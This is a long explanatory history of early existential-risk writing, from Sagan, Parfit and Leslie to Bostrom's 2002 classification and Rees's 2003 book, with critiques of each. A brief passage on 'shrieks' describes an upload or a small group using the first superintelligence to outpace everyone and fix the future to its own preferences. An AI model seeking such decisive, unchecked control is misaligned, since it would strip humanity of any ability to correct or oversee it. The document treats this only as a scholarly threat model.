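# How existential risk became a subject of study: the founding texts, 2002 to 2013

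## What had been written about human extinction before 2002

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a danger that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The study of such risks has since become a small academic field. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found 67 claims in the literature about how probable various hazards were, and named several research institutes that work on the subject. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a few papers and books, and one conference, between 2002 and 2013.

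Writers had taken human extinction seriously well before 2002, but they worked on separate parts of the subject. Climate scientists and strategists wrote about nuclear war, astronomers about asteroids, and physicists about the safety of their own experiments. A few philosophers asked how bad the end of humanity would be, mostly without asking what might cause it.

### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

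The best-known Cold War warnings of human extinction came from popular books. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) followed the last survivors of a nuclear war as the fallout reached them, and the journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that a full-scale war might end the species. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan complained that some policymakers dismissed such claims as alarmist or irrelevant. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published that year, he tried to identify a physical mechanism by which nuclear war could cause extinction.

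The mechanism was nuclear winter, an idea that started from work by the atmospheric scientists John Birks and Paul Crutzen. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), their colleague Richard Turco read that study, realised that a loss of sunlight could cause a severe drop in temperature, and coined the term. Turco, Sagan and three scientists at a NASA research centre then built the models. Bombs that explode in the air over cities start enormous fires, which send up black, oily smoke. Firestorms carry some of that soot into the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight, heating the upper air and leaving the ground below cold and dark. The heating also changes the circulation of the atmosphere, so that fine particles cross the equator within weeks and the Southern Hemisphere is affected too.

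Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers held about 18,000 strategic ones. He argued that hundreds of megatons of test explosions had not caused a nuclear winter because the tests were spread over many years, took place above deserts and coral atolls, and set no fires.

Carl Sagan took the warning about nuclear winter to the popular press in October 1983, two months before the paper came out in *Science*, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts. Some 600 people attended the conference where the findings were presented, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. A group of 40 biologists had assessed the results and concluded that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". That is a weak claim, and nobody has managed to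 make it much stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, a later and very gloomy account of the same science, still calls it debatable whether nuclear winter could kill everyone.

The possibility was enough for Sagan because of a calculation that opened his discussion of policy. Some people had argued that a war that killed everybody was only ten times worse than one that killed several hundred million. Sagan thought this left out nearly all of the victims. He assumed that the population would stay constant, that people would live about 100 years, and that humanity would last roughly ten million years, as a typical successful species does. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes with about five billion people in each, or some 500 trillion people yet to come. By that measure, extinction was a million times worse than the "modest" nuclear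 war. He added that one could also count the loss in culture and science, or in what past generations had contributed to descendants who would never live.

Calculations like this use expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A scheme that is certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. A scheme with a 1% chance of averting a disaster that would kill a million people has an expected value of 10,000 lives, although it has a 99% chance of achieving nothing. By Sagan's figure, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives. One can object to this result because the probability is far too small to measure, or because the calculation counts people who do not exist yet.

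### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit took up that second point a year after Sagan. On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book about rationality, personal identity and future generations, he asks the reader to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks whether the difference is larger between the first and second or between the second and third.

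Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. This is true of the number of deaths: with a world population of about five billion, the first war would kill 4.95 billion people and the second only 50 million more. Parfit believed the second difference was "very much greater" because of the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, civilisation so far would take up about 0.4 seconds, assuming it is 5,000 years old. The 99% war would leave survivors who could continue civilisation.

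Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of happiness, would say that extinction destroys almost all the happiness there could ever be. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would find extinction terrible because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. His favourite example was ethics without religion, which he considered the youngest and least advanced of these subjects.

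The comparison depends on two assumptions. The first is that the surviving 1% would recover, which Parfit does not argue for in making the comparison. If they sank into permanent misery, or died out a century later, the second gap would shrink to very little. The second assumption is that it matters whether future people exist. Many philosophers hold some form of person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, people who never exist suffer no loss, so the extra harm of the third outcome is almost entirely the harm to the last 50 million victims. Parfit rejected the view as a basis for thinking about future generations, but he admitted in the same chapter that he had not found the theory that should replace it.

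Even so, the thought had some influence on arguments about policy. McMahan (1986), a philosopher writing on nuclear deterrence, attacked the old question of whether it was better to be "red or dead". He wrote that perhaps its most important fault was that it ignored what a nuclear war would do to future generations.

### Asteroids, accelerators and two kinds of probability

For asteroids there were at least some data. Bostrom (2002) drew on this literature for his survey, *Existential Risks*. A body more than a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or one chance in 5,000 per century. Most such impacts would leave survivors, since extinction would probably take a body 3 to 10 kilometres wide. The one that scientists link to the end of the dinosaurs, 65 million years ago, was 10 to 15 kilometres wide. The risk of extinction is therefore real but very small, and the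 estimate is based on an observed frequency.

The risk that a physics experiment will cause human extinction cannot be estimated from past frequency, because no experiment has ever done so. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the people building the weapon worried that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Physicists now know that this could not have happened. Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because he uses probability in the subjective sense, as a degree of belief given the available evidence.

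When a die has been rolled under a cup, the result is already fixed, but a player who cannot see it should still put the probability of a six at one in six. The player should raise that to one in three if a reliable witness says the number is even. Nearly every overall estimate of the risk of extinction is also a probability that depends on what the estimator knows, including the estimates that look like statistics.

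Particle accelerators later revived the worry of 1945. In one scenario, an accelerator produces a lump of quark matter, a hypothetical dense form of matter, which converts everything it touches into more of itself. In the other, empty space is only provisionally stable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside, and a violent enough collision creates a bubble of altered space that spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays already collide with more energy than any machine can supply, and have not destroyed the Earth. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie (1996) was not wholly reassured. In *The end is nigh*, he pointed out that cosmic rays would make quark matter only in minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow.

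The Earth's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,024 planets with life each went through ten disasters, and every disaster had an even chance of sterilising the planet, life would survive on one of them on average. Astronomers who evolved there would find that life had survived all ten disasters, and might well conclude that it is hard to kill, even though each disaster was as likely as not to end it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors are around to collect the evidence. It distorts the record of disasters bad enough to prevent observers from existing much more than the record of smaller ones. Beard and colleagues say that most estimates of the larger dangers still ignore it.

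### Leslie's *The End of the World*

Leslie was also the first person to put nearly all of these hazards in one book. His publisher billed *The End of the World* (1996) as "the first comprehensive survey", and the list of risks, which a reviewer reproduced in full, makes that claim plausible. It begins with familiar dangers such as nuclear and biological warfare, ozone loss, greenhouse warming and disease, then moves on to supernovae, volcanoes, nanotechnology, "disasters connected with computers", a new big bang made in a laboratory, hostile extraterrestrials and a general unwillingness to rear children. Leslie also listed risks from philosophy. Some thinkers saw no tragedy in extinction, on the grounds that people who never exist cannot have a right to be born. He thought these thinkers were themselves a threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

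The doomsday argument, which Leslie credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter, set the book apart. Roughly one in ten of all the humans born so far are alive today, so if humanity dies out soon, our place in its history is fairly ordinary. If humanity lasts for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, we are among a tiny minority born very early. Leslie argued that we should hesitate to think our position so exceptional, and should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that humanity will die out soon.

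The standard illustration uses an urn that is equally likely to hold 10 or 100 numbered balls. Someone draws ball number 3. The probability of that draw is one in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and one in 100 if it holds 100, so the odds that it holds 10 rise from even to 10 to 1, or about 91%. Leslie claims that your place in the order of human births works like the number on the ball.

There are good reasons to doubt the doomsday argument. *Apocalypse not just now*, a long review of the book in the London Review of Books, accepts the reasoning about the urn but denies that it carries over to humans. Nobody drew you at random from all the humans who will ever live; the argument takes whoever is alive to consider it. The reviewer also points out that the reasoning depends on which balls the small urn holds. If it could hold *any* ten of the hundred, ball 3 might not have been in it, and drawing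 ball 3 is no evidence about the size of the urn. Bostrom also thought it a mistake to apply the argument to our actual case, though he allowed that it might be sound in theory. Beard and colleagues rate doomsday arguments and their relatives "Very Low" for rigour, and different authors have used them to support very different figures.

Leslie did not calculate his own estimates of the risk of extinction. In the book, he gives humanity a chance of "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries, which is why later writers attribute a 30% risk to him. But in a newspaper essay published a month before the book, he put the risk at 40%, up from about 5% before he took the doomsday argument into account. He suggested there that perhaps one human in 10,000 would live when we do if the species survived for many more centuries, against one in ten if it ended soon.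 With those numbers and the initial 5%, the urn formula gives a risk of about 98%. Leslie must have discounted the argument heavily, but he does not explain how in the essay.

*Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education by the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, made the more basic criticism that Leslie had not used actuaries' standard methods for combining several risks of death into one. Instead, Leslie had gone through the hazards one by one and then told readers what he felt "inclined to say".

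### Machines that copy themselves

The newest items on Leslie's list came from technologies that did not yet exist. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had described molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which tiny machines would build products atom by atom. A machine that can build almost anything can presumably build a copy of itself, and if each copy takes an hour, one machine becomes nearly 17 million in a day. Drexler hoped for cheap goods and better medicine, but he also described how replicators that escaped control might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Leslie thought this was probably two or three centuries away. He worried more about computers, since researchers in artificial intelligence often expected machines to overtake humans during the twenty-first century.

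Those researchers had in mind what is usually called superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field. A program that beats every human at chess would qualify only if it also outdid the best people at scientific research, running a company and persuading others.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a wide audience with an essay in the magazine *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might all be able to copy themselves. Nuclear weapons, he argued, need rare materials and a large industrial effort, whereas the new technologies might need little more than knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups or individuals. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous lines of research.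 Joy's standing in the industry made the essay hard to dismiss as science fiction, but it was one engineer's warning and offered no method for comparing the dangers.

By 2001, then, most of the ideas needed to study existential risk were already in print. Sagan and Parfit had explained why extinction might be far worse than any other disaster, but both were writing only about nuclear war. Leslie had compiled a long list of dangers and given an estimate of the total risk, but he could not derive the estimate from the list. The whole class of dangers had no agreed name. Nor was there a framework for comparing asteroid impacts, whose frequency had been measured, with a machine that nobody had built, or for including catastrophes that left people alive but permanently ruined their prospects. Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed. He attributed the neglect partly to the subject's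 speculative, interdisciplinary nature and partly to a dislike of thinking about anything so depressing.

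## Bostrom's 2002 paper: the definition and the four classes of existential risk

Bostrom first presented his own framework in April 2001, in a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. Drexler had co-founded the institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Bostrom then posted a "beefed-up version" on the institute's website, as he explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and wondered whether it might become one of the institute's white papers. Instead, Bostrom, then at Yale, published it in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go far beyond present human limits on health, intelligence and lifespan. Bostrom was one of them and had helped write the movement's FAQ. This background may help explain why nanotechnology heads his list of dangers and why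 he cared so much about what humanity might become.

### The grid and the definition

Bostrom described the size of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly each of them would be affected, and probability is the best current subjective estimate of how likely the harm is. He first classified risks by scope and intensity alone, which gave him six kinds.

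| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom called an outcome "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is terminal in this sense for one person, and permanent enslavement is for a people. Humanity could also suffer a terminal outcome and go on living. Bostrom's formal definition covers both extinction and this kind of survival, describing an existential risk as one where "an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ...".

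The word "permanently" narrows the definition considerably. Bostrom called a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years "extremely horrible events", but neither would qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. A worldwide dark age would count only if it never ended. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, although it might be terminal for the cities most likely to be targeted. He included an all-out war between the United States and Russia because nobody could be sure that people would survive it or that the survivors would rebuild.

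An outcome can be an existential disaster on Bostrom's definition even if nobody dies. This would be the case if people survived but permanently lost any chance of "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours. The end of *Homo sapiens* is not always an existential disaster, because the definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life". If people gradually turned themselves into something better until no ordinary humans remained, he would have no reason to count that as an existential disaster.

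### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. He took their names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang, and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. Bostrom listed eleven kinds, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were to end intelligent life, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. In this scenario, someone releases bacterium-sized replicators, which nobody has yet built, and they destroy the biosphere. Bostrom thought that such machines would be much easier to build than a defence against them and, like Joy, that they would be hard to police. He put grey goo, the accidental version,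 further down the list because careful engineers could prevent it, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature.

The fifth item, a genetically engineered disease, had better evidence behind it. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice had accidentally produced a mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had published their work openly. Nuclear war was the second item. The third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that whoever runs it switches it off. Bostrom admitted that this might look frivolous beside nuclear war, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until somebody refuted the argument for it.

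Bostrom's ranking is odd in places. He placed physics disasters above natural disease and asteroids, though he also wrote that such disasters seem impossible under the best current theories. He reasoned that physicists keep making unexpected discoveries, so they might stumble on a way to destroy the world that nobody has imagined. That is a fair point about ignorance, but it is hard to see how it justifies ranking accelerators above asteroids, which hit the Earth at a known rate.

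In a crunch, people survive but can never reach posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after people had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, leaving the survivors without the means to rebuild. Or a fundamentalist movement, religious or ecological, might take over the world, stop technological progress and use surveillance or mind control to prevent any revolt. Bostrom compared this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The transition to posthumanity might also be too difficult, which he called "technological arrest". He also listed the old worry that less intellectually gifted people have more children, but noted that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that human evolution was too slow to matter. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang.

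In a shriek, humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined an "upload", a human mind that engineers have copied from a brain into a computer. The upload might use each gain in intelligence to make itself cleverer still, until it was so far ahead that it could stop anyone else from following. The future would then reflect one person's preferences. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could do much the same. Bostrom thought shrieks substantially probable, but admitted that nobody can say exactly what counts as one without knowing what is desirable, a problem he did not try to resolve. For example, if a desirable future must include most of the people who are alive now, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years' time would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would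 be dead.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises, but the things we value gradually disappear from it. Bostrom explained in an appendix how this could happen. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do. Minds that spent part of their resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth, and might die out. A society could tax the others to protect its hobbyists, but would then fall behind any neighbour that did not. He thought the only way out might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government. This is an uncomfortable conclusion, because he also lists a world government that nobody can overthrow as both a crunch and a shriek. The other whimper he considered was conquest by hostile aliens in the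 distant future, which he was content to leave to our descendants.

### Why ordinary risk management fails

People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it, after which the survivors work out what went wrong and change their habits. Bostrom's examples ranged from poisonous foods and car accidents to Chernobyl and the two world wars. An extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it, so he concluded that people would have to foresee new threats and pay for precautions against them.

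Bostrom also doubted that our instincts or institutions would help much. Humans and their cultures evolved among dangers that killed some people but left survivors who could learn from them. He thought there had probably been no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from asteroids and comets. People may therefore find it hard to sufficiently fear something that has never happened.

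Safety from extinction is hard to fund because it is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a defence against some threat costs $10 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of 100 countries. Together they would gain ten times what it costs, but no country would buy it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Bostrom added that the harm from existential risks is greater still if we count the welfare of future generations.

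The argument about incentives is the most secure of these, since it applies to any global public good. The claim about trial and error is more open to dispute. Schuster and Woods, in "Endgame Philosophy", a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), objected that it assumes a doomsday weapon or an artificial intelligence that works perfectly from the first day. A technology that develops in stages will probably cause smaller accidents first, and people can learn from those. The mousepox virus was one such accident. Smaller asteroid impacts are similarly useful, as Bostrom noted, because they help scientists estimate the risk of a large one. But the mousepox researchers published their results anyway, which suggests that a warning is not always enough.

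### The 25% judgement

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the chance that humanity will avoid disaster and reach a posthuman world. The direct way is to give each kind of disaster a probability, add them up and subtract the total from one. This works if each figure is the chance that a particular disaster will be the one that prevents this outcome. If the figures are separate risks, addition exaggerates the danger: two independent risks of 50% add up to 100%, but the chance of surviving both is 25%. Bracewell had complained that Leslie ignored the standard methods for combining risks. Bostrom ranked his disasters but gave none of them a probability, so he had nothing to combine. His ranking is compatible with five dangers at 5% each, which add up to 25%, or at 1% each, which add up to 5%.

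The indirect way starts from general facts about our situation, which might limit the answer without guesses about future technology. One is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life. Bostrom inferred that at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space must be extremely improbable, a step known as the Great Filter. If it came early, for example at the emergence of the first molecules that copied themselves, humanity has already been lucky. If it lies ahead, perhaps nearly every civilisation destroys itself soon after it reaches a certain level of technology. Finding traces of life that evolved independently on another planet, especially multicellular life, would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. But biologists know of several past steps that may have been improbable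 enough to be the filter, so Bostrom concluded that the paradox could give us only "subtle hints".

Bostrom did not derive an estimate of the risk from observation selection effects either, since he rejected the doomsday argument in practice. These effects weaken the reassurance we can take from our past survival, but they do not show how large the risk is. He admitted that nobody yet had the theory needed to decide whether natural disasters are more common than they look.

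The simulation argument is stranger. If one civilisation in a thousand reached the posthuman stage, and each of those ran a million detailed simulations of histories like ours, there would be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. Someone who could not tell the difference should then think it about 99.9% likely that theirs was simulated. This conclusion can be avoided only if one of the two starting numbers is very small. Bostrom therefore argued that anyone who rejects the idea that we live in a simulation must accept either that we are almost certain never to become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run many such simulations. He found this pessimistic, but only the first possibility is a disaster for us. He also did not say how likely each of the two is, or how likely it is that we are simulated.

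Lastly, Bostrom considered whether human psychology distorts our estimates. People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so they may overrate disasters that make a good story, which he called the good-story bias. Few films show humanity dying out suddenly, because that would make a dull plot. He suggested correcting for the bias by raising the probability of boring disasters and lowering that of exciting ones. He considered one common film plot, a conventional war against robots about as clever as we are, extremely unlikely. There is also evidence that people are too confident about themselves. In one survey, 94% of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet he called the data on risk perception "ambiguous", and warned that biases about personal risks may not carry over to the fate of the species.

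Bostrom wrote that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and said he had no room to go into the details.

The arguments in the paper do not support a figure as high as 25%. Bostrom himself said the indirect ones provide hints and warnings. The remaining argument is that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with new technologies. Bostrom thought we had no reason at all to assume that the products of advanced civilisation would not destroy us. This is a good argument against confidently choosing a very low number, but it does not make 25% more reasonable than 5%. Nuclear war is the only risk for which he reported a high estimate from somebody in a position to know. President Kennedy is said to have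 once put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, though such a war would not necessarily have caused extinction.

The figure also has no time limit. A 25% risk over one century works out to about one in 350 every year, which is alarming, but over roughly 290,000 years it works out to one in a million per year, which few people would worry about. Bostrom discussed which dangers were greatest over the next two centuries or so, but he did not attach the 25% to that period. The figure also covers more than extinction, since it includes futures in which people live on without becoming posthuman. Even if the risk were only about 1%, he thought, the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake, and this more modest claim is much easier to defend.

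### Preemptive force

In discussing the first item on his list of bangs, Bostrom asked the reader to suppose that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have their own. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, and a reliable defence against them is much further off. Sooner or later, he argued, a hate group or a lone psychopath would release a replicator and destroy the biosphere. He concluded that the only option would be to restrict assemblers everywhere until the defence was ready.

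Bostrom hoped that most countries would agree to this. If one refused, the others should first try persuasion and pressure, then use force if these failed. He thought the need to prevent humankind's destruction would override the normal respect for national sovereignty. A country's decision to go ahead without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", even if the country had attacked nobody, because the decision would put the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The intervention should go no further than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the country's people, most of whom would have had little say in the decision. He wanted the public to discuss such cases in advance, since democracies find it hard to act against a danger they have not yet seen.

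If one accepts everything in the story, the conclusion is difficult to reject, because respecting sovereignty would lead to the death of everyone, including the people of the sovereign country. But the facts assumed in the story are the ones a real government would find hardest to establish. The fear in 1945 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was reasonable but mistaken. It would have fallen well short of Bostrom's test, which allows a strike only where disaster is highly probable. Still, governments can be confident and wrong. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

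The strike could also provoke a nuclear war, which was second on Bostrom's list, because a country capable of building the first assemblers might well have nuclear weapons or an ally that did. Bostrom did not discuss how to compare this risk with the risk from assemblers.

Other critics worried about how people in power would use the argument. Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a long critique of the field, while at existential risk research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. In their 2024 revision, they saw "a clear danger" in basing authoritative recommendations on speculative thought experiments. Leaders who treat an issue as a matter of national security can more easily take it out of ordinary politics and claim emergency powers. Their main example was the atomic bomb, which American governments used to justify extraordinary secrecy and to give the president sole authority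 to launch an attack. Schuster and Woods added that several powers might declare different emergencies at once and act preemptively against whatever each feared most.

This suggests that Bostrom's rule is dangerous to adopt in advance, because a government that was mistaken about the threat would feel just as entitled to use it as one that was correct. This does not rule out that a preemptive strike could sometimes be right.

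### The dispute over "potential"

Many critics object to the definition. Cremer and Kemp argued that the founders of the field had built into it a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp asked readers to imagine that people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years, without major technological progress. On the techno-utopian view, this is an existential disaster, and so is a nuclear war that kills everyone soon. Cremer and Kemp thought few people would find the two morally equivalent.

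They took this from "technological maturity", a term Bostrom introduced only in 2013, but the crunches of 2002 have much the same implication. The word "equivalent" is less fair. Bostrom put both outcomes in the same category without claiming that they were equally bad. He did not say how much worse one was than the other, though, so a reader could easily think he considered them equivalent.

Cremer and Kemp cited two surveys to show how unusual these values are. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The other, a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. The figures suggest that techno-utopians are a small minority, although nobody knows what the general public would say about transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that this does not make the values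 wrong. The worry is that a small group might decide which risks everyone else should run.

Schuster and Woods made a similar point about technological arrest: Bostrom counts it as a failure if people just carry on being human. CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, has published a criticism of the "strange wording" that makes "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might one day be artificial, the thing to protect. The philosopher Émile Torres came to the question from inside the field, having published an introduction to existential risks in 2017 and spent several months at the Cambridge centre in 2019, according to Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*. Torres once used a definition of existential risk built on our "cosmic endowment" of usable energy. In a later conversation with the writer R. U. Sirius, *TESCREALism.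 Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres called the idea of potential "really central to longtermism" and traced it back to Bostrom's 2002 discussion of the transition to a posthuman civilisation.

Schuster and Woods objected to what the definition leaves out, and found it callous to classify genocide as a local risk. Those who commit genocide, they argued, try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for ever, which sounds like permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection, and wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or unimportant. The grid classifies disasters only by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. But Bostrom also described the worst catastrophes in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and claimed that they had not significantly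 changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. These statements go beyond classification, and the critics were right to object to them.

The best reply to the charge of transhumanism is that Bostrom's definition does not mention posthumanity, which appears only in his descriptions of the four classes. Other people can take "potential" to mean whatever they value. Parfit's second group, who cared about science, art and justice, could accept the definition without any interest in longer lives or digital minds. The philosopher Toby Ord later took this approach in *The Precipice* (2020). As Cremer and Kemp described his view, our potential is the entire set of possible futures, and humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time to decide which of them it wants.

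This reply works well for a totalitarian world government, whose subjects have lost the ability to change their minds. Most people would consider that a terrible loss whether or not they hoped to become posthuman. The reply works less well for technological arrest, because nobody has taken anything away. People may be free and content, but have found some things too hard to build. Cremer and Kemp also doubted that anyone could stay neutral for long, since we cannot recognise a threat to our potential, or a dystopia, without some idea of what a good future is. They credited Bostrom with stating his values openly, which makes them easier to reject.

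Most of the paper would still hold if posthumanity were dropped from the definition of a crunch. All the bangs would remain, and Bostrom advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. Bostrom's values matter more when he discusses technology. He wrote that without it, our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil". This is true by his definition, because failing to develop technological civilisation is itself an existential disaster. Anyone who would be happy with a permanently simpler world has no reason to accept that claim.

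Bostrom also had a more practical argument against bans. He thought a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible to suppress, especially if it needed no rare materials or large factories. With self-replicating machines, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. His argument does not depend on transhumanism, and people can test it against history. Cremer and Kemp pointed to weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited its hostile use, and further research seems to have dwindled. But self-replicating machines might be far more tempting to build and much easier to hide.

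## Martin Rees's Our Final Century (2003) and its even odds for civilisation

A year after Bostrom's paper, a much better-known author brought the subject to general readers. Sir Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal (an honorary title), had already written several popular books about the universe when *Our Final Century* appeared in Britain in the spring of 2003. It was published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, Rees explained that it grew out of years of talks on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. He did not claim to be an expert on most of the sciences involved, and tried to quote people who were.

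### What the odds cover

Rees put the odds that "our present civilization" would survive to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". He told Vision that he saw a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, but thought it unlikely that anything would kill everyone. In June 2003 he told Newsweek's Brian Braiker more bluntly that "we won't be wiped out".

This makes the figure hard to compare with the earlier ones, though a reader could accept all three without contradiction. Leslie's 30% was for extinction within five centuries, and Bostrom's 25% was for any permanent loss of humanity's potential, at any time. Rees considered only one century, but he included collapses from which people might eventually recover, which Bostrom would have excluded.

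Much of the press turned the claim into odds of extinction. Walker (2003), in the BBC profile *Sir Martin Rees*, began by giving "the human race" a 50/50 chance of surviving another century, and quoted Rees's own sentence about civilisation further down. King (2003), in the Spectator article *Worst possible scenarios*, gave the same odds for "humankind". Newsweek introduced its interview with a warning that humankind might not survive the next 100 years, according to a copy posted to a web forum (ARTelevision, 2003, *Welcome to the World's Final Century!*). According to Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse*, a Reuters story claimed that Rees "calculates" the odds of an "apocalyptic disaster" at about 50%, up from 20% a century earlier. Yetman (2026) repeated the mistake 23 years later in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*.

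Rees called the book *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher deleted the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. He joked in the New Statesman (2014) that the American change was made because "Americans seek instant gratification". The British edition's blurb, reproduced on the bookseller QBD's page for *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, applies the 50/50 chance to "our species" rather than to civilisation.

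Rees was partly responsible too. The physicist Robert Park quoted the whole passage in *End of the world?*, his review for Issues in Science and Technology. Right after the sentence about civilisation, Rees warned that technology could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future", and that this century might decide whether the universe fills with complex life or with "nothing but base matter". The 50% applies to the collapse of civilisation, but the stakes he describes are those of extinction. Multiplying the two, as in Sagan's calculation, gives an expected loss that Rees never defended.

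### How a few people could do so much harm

Rees summarised his argument in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), published in the Times Higher Education Supplement shortly before the book came out. In the twentieth century, only the few people who controlled the superpowers' nuclear weapons could have destroyed civilisation, but he suggested that new technology might give ordinary citizens the same power. If millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. He expected people to change in many ways by mid-century, perhaps even in personality, but thought there would still be embittered loners. An attacker would need only the mindset of someone who designs computer viruses, not an organised network. He said in a 2006 lecture that "in a global village there will be global village idiots", as Physics Today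 reported in *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006).

A tiny share of dangerous people might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that each person with access to some technology has an independent one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster with it, on purpose or by accident. If *N* people have access for *T* years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(*N* × *T*).

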